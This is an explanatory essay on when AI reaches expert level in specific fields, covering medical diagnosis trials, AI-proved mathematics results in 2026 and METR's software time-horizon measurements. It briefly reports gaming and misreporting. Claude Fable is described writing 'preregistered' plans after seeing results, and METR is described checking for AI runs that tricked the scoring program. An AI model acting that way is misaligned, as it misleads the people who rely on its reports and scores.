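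If a program can test the finished job, the system can start again after a failure. Ten independent attempts at a job with a 36% success rate will produce at least one success about 99% of the time. The 20-step argument is therefore much weaker in fields with good tests, which include a lot of programming.

It still applies where nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one, or where a second attempt would repeat the first mistake. A system that has misunderstood what the client wants, for example, will probably misunderstand it again on each new attempt. Some steps also can't be undone, such as giving a patient a drug that they then swallow.

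### How much expense and supervision to allow

Retrying also costs money. The working definition is about ability, so an expensive system can meet it, but there has to be some limit on cost. An AI that needed a million attempts and $10 million to draft an ordinary contract would match a lawyer only in an odd sense. A forecaster could reasonably require that the work cost no more than a professional would charge, or state that cost doesn't matter.

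The presence of a supervisor doesn't show that an AI system needs one. Google tested AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, on 98 real patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, a doctor watched every conversation live and could interrupt at any time. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though the supervisors flagged one hallucination (a false statement made up by the AI) and offered clarifications in five cases.

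Zero stops in 98 conversations is a good result, but it doesn't show that the doctor was unnecessary. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing 98 in a row that didn't. A busy family doctor can see that many patients in a week, so a 3% rate would mean several dangerous conversations a month.

Human professionals also work under some supervision. Colleagues review each other's difficult cases, and hospitals audit their doctors. A sensible standard would allow an AI no more expert oversight than a competent human in the same job gets.

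### What the gaps look like now

Jaggedness means that a system is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that look similar or easier. Early chatbots could write a passable essay but struggled to count. In November 2026, Mollick described trials of Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, and found that simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem. He called the model "almost" AGI and tried to describe what was still missing.

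In one trial, Fable had to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that customers wouldn't get enough for their money. The trial therefore showed that Fable can plan a business but left open whether it can run one. Mollick suspects the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

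Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The finished website covers 35 major works and draws on Auden's published scholarship, and Mollick found no major errors in it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and when he complained, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

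The third trial was original research. Fable found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, without a comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick rates the work above what he would expect from second-year PhD students, and it took less than an hour of his time. But the paper runs to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. Instead, Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

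One enthusiast ran these trials, and no human professional did the same tasks for comparison. Still, they suggest that the weak point has moved from producing the work to judging it. Whether that disqualifies Fable depends on who has to supply the judgement. Any client might tell a human designer "This is boring." But noticing that a reading ignores Auden's own views, or that a research plan is dated after the results, takes someone who knows what to look for, and under the working definition the AI has to notice such problems itself.

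### What an obvious mistake proves

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say they think people read too much into AI's odd failures. They describe AI as a "strange intelligence", which gets its results by unfamiliar methods and so goes wrong in unfamiliar places. If all minds sat on a single scale of intelligence, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would be far below us, since no person would do that. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it in ways no human eye would notice, even though the program labels a huge range of ordinary pictures correctly. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

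A single brilliant score doesn't prove that a machine has broad ability, for the same reason that a single absurd error doesn't disprove high ability. People who do well on IQ tests are often good at other things too, but that is a pattern in humans. A machine can do well on the same puzzles without having any of the abilities that usually go with them in people.

This is a good argument against inferring one ability from another, but it doesn't excuse failures at the job itself. It would hardly matter if an AI surgeon miscounted the letters in a word, but losing count of the swabs inside a patient would matter a great deal. A forecaster therefore needs to ask whether the failed task belongs to the domain and how often the system fails at it. Strange mistakes may also be more dangerous than equally frequent familiar ones, because workplace safeguards are built around the mistakes people make.

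### The replacement test

Some forecasters avoid many of these choices by using a replacement test, in which an AI reaches the threshold for a field when an employer would rather give up its human specialists than give up the AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses versions of this test for software engineering and AI research.

The advantage is that nobody has to list the tasks or agree on their weights. If an AI is excellent at diagnosis but can't calm patients, a hospital's preference reflects how much it values each skill. It also reflects the AI's reliability, since the hospital has to deal with the mistakes.

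Unfortunately, the preference also depends on the AI's price. Suppose a clinic's dermatologists do $6 million worth of work a year and cost $4 million, while its AI does $3 million worth and costs $100,000. The clinic nets $2 million from the doctors and $2.9 million from the AI, so if it had to lose one, it would keep the AI, even though the AI does half as much work. If the developer then raised the price to $1.5 million, the clinic would keep the doctors, and the AI would fail the test without having got any worse.

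If the law lets only licensed humans prescribe, a clinic without doctors can't treat most of its patients, however good its software is. Patients might also stop using the AI if the clinic gave up its doctors. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at an institute at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where AMIE's trial took place, told TechTarget that research suggests patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human providers.

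One way to fix the test is to assume that the humans and the AI cost the same and that law and custom allow either. But the employer then has to judge how well the AI would do the whole job, which the test was meant to avoid. The test works best where price, law and trust matter little, for example when an AI company uses its own model for its own programming.

### Diagnosis on paper

Medicine is a hard case because the evidence looks so strong. Microsoft presented the MAI-DxO results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the test was much more demanding than the multiple-choice exams that first made medical AI well known. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The diagnostician, human or AI, gets two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order medical tests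 or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the file has no result for a medical test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 counts as correct and means roughly that the patient's treatment would stay the same.

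MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for inconsistencies. Its 83% came from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The published study also included 325 emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

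The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison on the hardest cases favors the system. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, while the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. The emergency cases are fairer to a generalist, and the system kept a large lead on them. But these were not typical emergency patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that they had all been admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that the set left out people who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the remaining diagnoses counted as correct may be wrong.

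The study also roughly shows how much self-checking helps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, so the panel added about four percentage points. It added far more to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The panel did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. One possible reason is that the same model plays every doctor, so the doctor who argues against a diagnosis may share the blind spots of the one who proposed it.

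In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, said of the older multiple-choice tests that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." That's a fair complaint, but it also applies to the new test, where each case starts with a short written summary and the patient then answers questions in clinical language.

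### Prescriptions for acne

Utah is trying nearly the opposite, with real patients and an easy medical problem. Since October 5, 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue first-time acne prescriptions to adults there. Patients fill in a questionnaire and photograph their face from several angles, and the AI scores the acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

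Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians check every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, they check afterwards. From then on, they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to move up a stage the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug.

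This is a sensible way to find out how much supervision a system needs, but the samples are small. If only 10 of the first 100 patients were unsuitable, an AI that missed a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The company has other evidence, including an agreement rate above 96% in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Agreement with doctors is also only an indirect measure of whether patients' skin improves.

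The pilot shows why a replacement test would be hard to interpret in medicine, where any of several factors could change a clinic's choice between the app and a dermatologist without changing how well the app treats acne. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Utah had to set aside its licensing law before the app could prescribe, and each prescription still carries a clinician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that accepting a company into a trial is not an endorsement of its product. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required to practise alone.

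### The rest of a doctor's job

By the working definition, Nolla's app is a narrow AI, because it does a fixed family of tasks and passes everything else to a human. MAI-DxO is much broader, but it covers only the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis. Even together they leave out a large part of a physician's work:

- examining a patient by hand and carrying out procedures
- getting a reliable history from someone who is confused, embarrassed or in pain
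- choosing treatment for serious illness, and fitting it around the patient's other diseases and drugs
- changing the plan over months when a treatment fails (Nolla refers patients who aren't improving to a clinician, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*)
- giving bad news and helping the patient decide what to do
- deciding which of several patients needs help first
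- working with nurses, specialists, families and insurers

AMIE's trial covers a little of this, since AMIE took histories from real people. The doctors' final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Libnanews adds that evaluators, who didn't know which plans came from the AI, found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no full medical record and couldn't examine anyone, which partly explains the difference. One clinician worried that a patient had become anxious because AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer, among the possibilities. Lymphoma was medically possible, so a test of diagnostic accuracy might well have counted the suggestion in AMIE's favour.

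Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, alongside their normal care, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The trial would replace the Gatekeeper with real people, who forget things and describe their symptoms less clearly than a case file does. Doctors would still do the examinations and procedures, so even an excellent result would support a claim only about diagnosis, not about medicine as a whole.

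## Whether mathematics already shows a domain mastered within a year

No AI can yet do a doctor's whole job, but AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, though it could help an expert who was stuck. Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* that AI rose during 2026 from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

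One could argue from precedent that some other field could get its narrow AGI in 2027, because AI went in about a year from giving useful help in mathematics to solving the field's most famous problems.

The argument relies on two assumptions that are easy to accept too quickly: that AI has mastered mathematics and not just part of it, and that some other field shares whatever made the progress in mathematics possible.

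### The results, from May to December 2026

At the end of 2025 the results were still small. UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved a version of a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for nearly 30 years. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, described such problems as the lowest-hanging fruit. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the model's proofs were probably right, but that experts rejected one the company had been confident about.

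The unit distance problem came next, in May. It asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows barely faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, gives ε as roughly 10^−38, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed ε above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), OpenAI had given the model only the statement of the problem, and mathematicians then verified the answer.

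At that point a sceptic could still say that AI was finding things people had overlooked. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says experts probably missed the counterexample because they believed the conjecture, and would have found it if they had spent the same time looking for one.

The next results were harder to explain this way. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems too hard to solve exactly. One is to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always gets at least about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least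 as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof comes with a computer-checked certificate. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper in the release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, and the Unique Games proof isn't among them.

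Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false switches so that many conditions, each involving three switches, all hold. It held that the work must grow exponentially, so that adding some fixed number of switches always doubles it. The AI found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that and which counts all the solutions instead of finding just one. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI published a computer-checkable proof and that a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams would explain it. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. Anthropic refuted it separately, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

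A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be, and mathematicians can estimate very closely how many there are below any given number. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says in his announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he chose the line of attack by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Specialists certified the proof by computer the next day.

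On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Class groups measure how badly the usual factorisation into primes fails in other number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents and that a computer checked the main theorems.

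The AI worked most independently in May and October, and people steered the work in November and December, so human guidance did not shrink steadily over these months.

### What a computer check covers

A program called Lean checked these proofs. An ordinary proof skips many steps because a specialist can fill them in. In Lean, the writer spells out every step in a programming language, and the software confirms that each one follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. A wrong argument fails the check, however convincing it looks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this spares mathematicians much of the work of rechecking proofs by hand.

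The obstacle to writing formal proofs used to be spelling out every step. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, defines the "de Bruijn factor" as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. In September the blog suggested that this factor might be very large in complexity theory, which would explain why few theorems from that field existed in Lean. Within weeks, AI had produced Lean proofs of two of the field's biggest results. AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and another model put that proof into Lean in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

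Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that separate programs then rechecked the proof. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

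The October release shows why checking proofs in Lean matters. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Three out of 722 is a low failure rate, but none of the three had a Lean proof, so a reader had to catch the error.

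### Proving theorems and doing the rest of the job

Whether AI has mastered mathematics depends first on how the domain is defined. If the domain is settling precisely stated mathematical questions, the AI is clearly broad within it, since the October results range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. Open problems are also unfamiliar more or less by definition.

The model also performs well above the level of a competent professional. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and if each family of results settles one problem, it solved about 9% of them. The average solution took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and an ordinary mathematician who spent three hours on each of the same problems would probably solve none. The one real gap in this evidence is that OpenAI hasn't published which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims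 to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes. The failures might be concentrated in an area where professionals do better.

The working definition also requires that no expert fill the system's gaps. No expert did so for the results that came from one prompt and passed Lean. So narrow AGI for proving theorems seems to have arrived, or come very close, by October 2026.

Proving theorems has fixed rules, as chess does, but it is far more open because a hard proof often needs new objects and intermediate theorems that nobody had thought of. That is a reason to count proving as a domain rather than a single task, though it is still only part of what mathematicians do.

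People also choose the problems, including the 4,000 that OpenAI used, and Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than humans at making conjectures. There is some evidence that AI can find its own direction. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but came across a different result about the zeta function. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, according to Anthropic. Seeing that a failed attempt contains something publishable is a small part of choosing what to work on.

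Mathematicians also build theories, meaning ideas that outlast the problem they came from. The evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis mostly used familiar ideas, which people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the November proof, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), was that it contained something new. It will take longer to find out whether other mathematicians can use it.

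Explaining proofs has been the weakest part of AI's work in mathematics. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's paper on the night it appeared. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband (Aaronson, 2026), includes messages in which she called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, it pieced together a sensible answer from claims scattered across the paper.

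Alpöge's proof was harder to read. It had 17 million lines of code, and he admits that he doesn't understand all of it. But people soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The gap in explanation might therefore close quickly, although so far human experts have had to close it.

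Refereeing is now about half automatic, because Lean can check a proof for errors but not for novelty or importance. None of the results tests teaching. So if the domain is the whole profession of mathematics, the evidence is very strong for one task and patchy or absent for the others.

### Whether understanding is the real product

Many mathematicians would say that this ranks the tasks in the wrong order of importance. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models could now solve major open problems in many areas, but objected to companies using such problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat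 to field*, 2026). They wrote that students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources.

In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), Terence Tao compares AI proofs to gym machines that lift the weights for you without making anyone stronger. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, in case bots collect and solve them.

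Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the meaning of "understanding" has always changed. For example, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups spans thousands of pages and several decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen argues that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it does for some human proofs.

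Moshkovitz's messages are better evidence that AI can produce ideas as well as answers, because they describe what the AI made. She complained about the writing but was amazed by the mathematics. Proofs of this kind depend on a code, a way of storing information with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal tampering. Researchers had several standard codes to choose from, and Moshkovitz had hopes for one that seemed natural to her, but the AI instead invented what she called "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive method. She concluded that people have a lot to learn from it. These are one expert's first impressions, but few people were better placed to recognise the code if it were a familiar idea in disguise.

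If the goal of mathematics is human understanding, an AI that produces a new construction nobody understands has supplied very good raw material but left much of the work undone. Whether that matters depends on the employer. A company that only needs to know whether an algorithm can exist might already prefer the AI to its mathematicians, but a university that has to train students would not.

### Who supplied the ideas

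The dispute over credit is partly about etiquette, but it also bears on how much the AI did by itself. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of Astra. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI said at first that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation, according to Scientific American.

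The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more personal dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that the two had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Its effort used about 10,000 agents, and its researchers carried ideas from one group of agents to another.

Mathematicians and AI companies don't agree on who should be named as the author when AI contributes to a paper. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

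Using earlier ideas doesn't count against an AI's ability, because every mathematician does it. Failing to cite them is a small mark against it, since a professional should know where an idea came from, and in August human experts had to supply the missing history. Who chose the approach matters more. Alpöge picked the direction that led to the Riemann proof, so the proof doesn't show Claude would have found that direction alone. The less famous October results are better evidence of an AI working without an expert.

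### What made mathematics so favourable

Mathematics has three advantages that most work lacks. A program can check the result. A failed proof wastes only some computing time and harms nobody. And nobody has to run a physical experiment or wait to see how a patient responds.

These advantages reinforce each other. Even if every failed attempt in October had taken as long as a successful one, the 372 families would have needed about 32 hours of computing each instead of three, which is still very little for a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. But without Lean, someone would have to read thousands of long, badly written manuscripts to find the few hundred that worked. The same kind of check also helps train the system, by supplying the reward for reinforcement learning.

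Other fields share some of these features:

| Field | Fast, reliable check | Cheap attempts | Free of the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | yes, with Lean | yes | yes |
| Programming | partly, since tests miss some faults | yes | mostly |
| AI research | partly, since a score captures only some goals | only for small experiments | mostly |
| Theoretical physics | for the mathematics only | yes | until someone tests the theory |
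| Legal research | only for details, such as whether a case exists | yes | yes |
| Diagnosis | often slow | only on old or simulated cases | no |
| Driving | for crashes, but less so for poor judgement | only in simulation | no |

Theoretical computer science has all three, and AI transformed it in the same month as the rest of mathematics. This only weakly supports the argument from precedent, because the field is a branch of mathematics and the same checker verified its theorems.

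Physics is a better test because part of it is mathematical and part depends on experiment. In October, OpenAI also announced a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist, which is a mathematical question. But a theory can be mathematically sound and still not describe the universe. In UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the head of the startup Physical Superintelligence says physics differs from mathematics because experiments have to confirm what the computer finds. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

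Legal research could help show which of mathematics' advantages matters most. Like mathematics, it involves only text, and drafts take very little time or money to produce, but no program can tell whether a legal argument is sound. If AI lags far behind in law, automatic proof checking was probably the main reason it mastered proving so quickly, whereas equally fast progress in law would mean that checking mattered less than it seems.

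Another advantage of mathematics was its large stock of ready-made problems. Over the centuries, mathematicians have written down thousands of open questions so precisely that OpenAI could give them to a model unchanged. No profession keeps a comparable list of unsolved business disputes or undiagnosed patients with all the relevant information recorded.

The "year" also followed several years of earlier progress. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The precedent therefore covers the last stage of progress, from helping experts to outdoing them, and is weak evidence about fields where AI doesn't yet help experts much.

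For fields that have reached that stage, it does undermine one common reason for doubt, which is that experts don't expect a sudden jump. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. (There are seven of these, each with a $1 million prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one.)

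In mathematics, however, AI improved suddenly only at the checkable part of the work, and its progress on the rest of mathematicians' work has only begun. A forecaster who applies this precedent to another field should expect AI to improve first at the checkable part there too. In legal research, that part might be little more than confirming that the cited cases exist.

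## Whether the trend in software engineering reaches the threshold in a year

A program can check much of the work in software engineering, as it can in mathematics. Software engineering also has a regular measurement of AI progress, which mathematics lacked. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates the length of programming task at which the leading systems succeed half the time. That length has grown so steadily since 2019 that many forecasters simply extrapolate the trend.

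The line suggests an argument that software will get its narrow AGI by the end of 2027:

1. The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months.
2. It will keep doubling at that rate for another year.
3. A year of such growth is enough to reach the threshold at which AI could replace a company's software engineers.
4. Success on METR's tasks tracks success at real engineering work.

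The first premise is fairly well supported. The third is hard to reconcile with simple arithmetic, and forecasters now disagree mostly about the fourth.

### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI can run. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person.

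METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI six times on every task and scores the results with a program. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. Debugging a system in which every fix uncovers another fault can count as a long task, but a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

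METR then fits a curve to each AI's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it like this:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. A stronger AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes both sides zero. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and the gap between the two is bigger when β is smaller.

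The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons can be large. In May 2026, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but its 80% horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that took a programmer about 4 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the task length at 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

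The doubling time depends on the start date. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of four months is close to the middle figure.

These rates seem fairly reliable. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were off by as much as individual programmers differ from each other, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the date of any milestone by about five months.

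Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, and some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was easier than the increase in task length suggests. This doesn't much weaken the recent trend, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length.

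The bigger problem is that METR has too few hard tasks. To find the length at which an AI starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the AI can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones, and the confidence interval for that length ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy." For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

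So the first premise is well supported up to about the spring of 2026. After that, the old tests can show that models are still improving, but not how fast.

### METR's newer tests

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full report's title includes the further claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

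The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

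Neither task is ordinary software engineering, but the first failure is still relevant because good engineers regularly design tests that measure the right thing.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on a supply of long tasks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is better value only below it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, but the result is a warning that an agent that is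 good value on a small job can still waste money on a large one.

### Whether the pace will last another year

METR says it has seen no evidence that the growth is slowing. That is some reason to expect it to continue for another year, since a trend that has lasted seven years will usually last an eighth.

The faster trend is much more recent, though. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. It forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers got an unusual boost by moving a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and this can't continue once that share is sizable.

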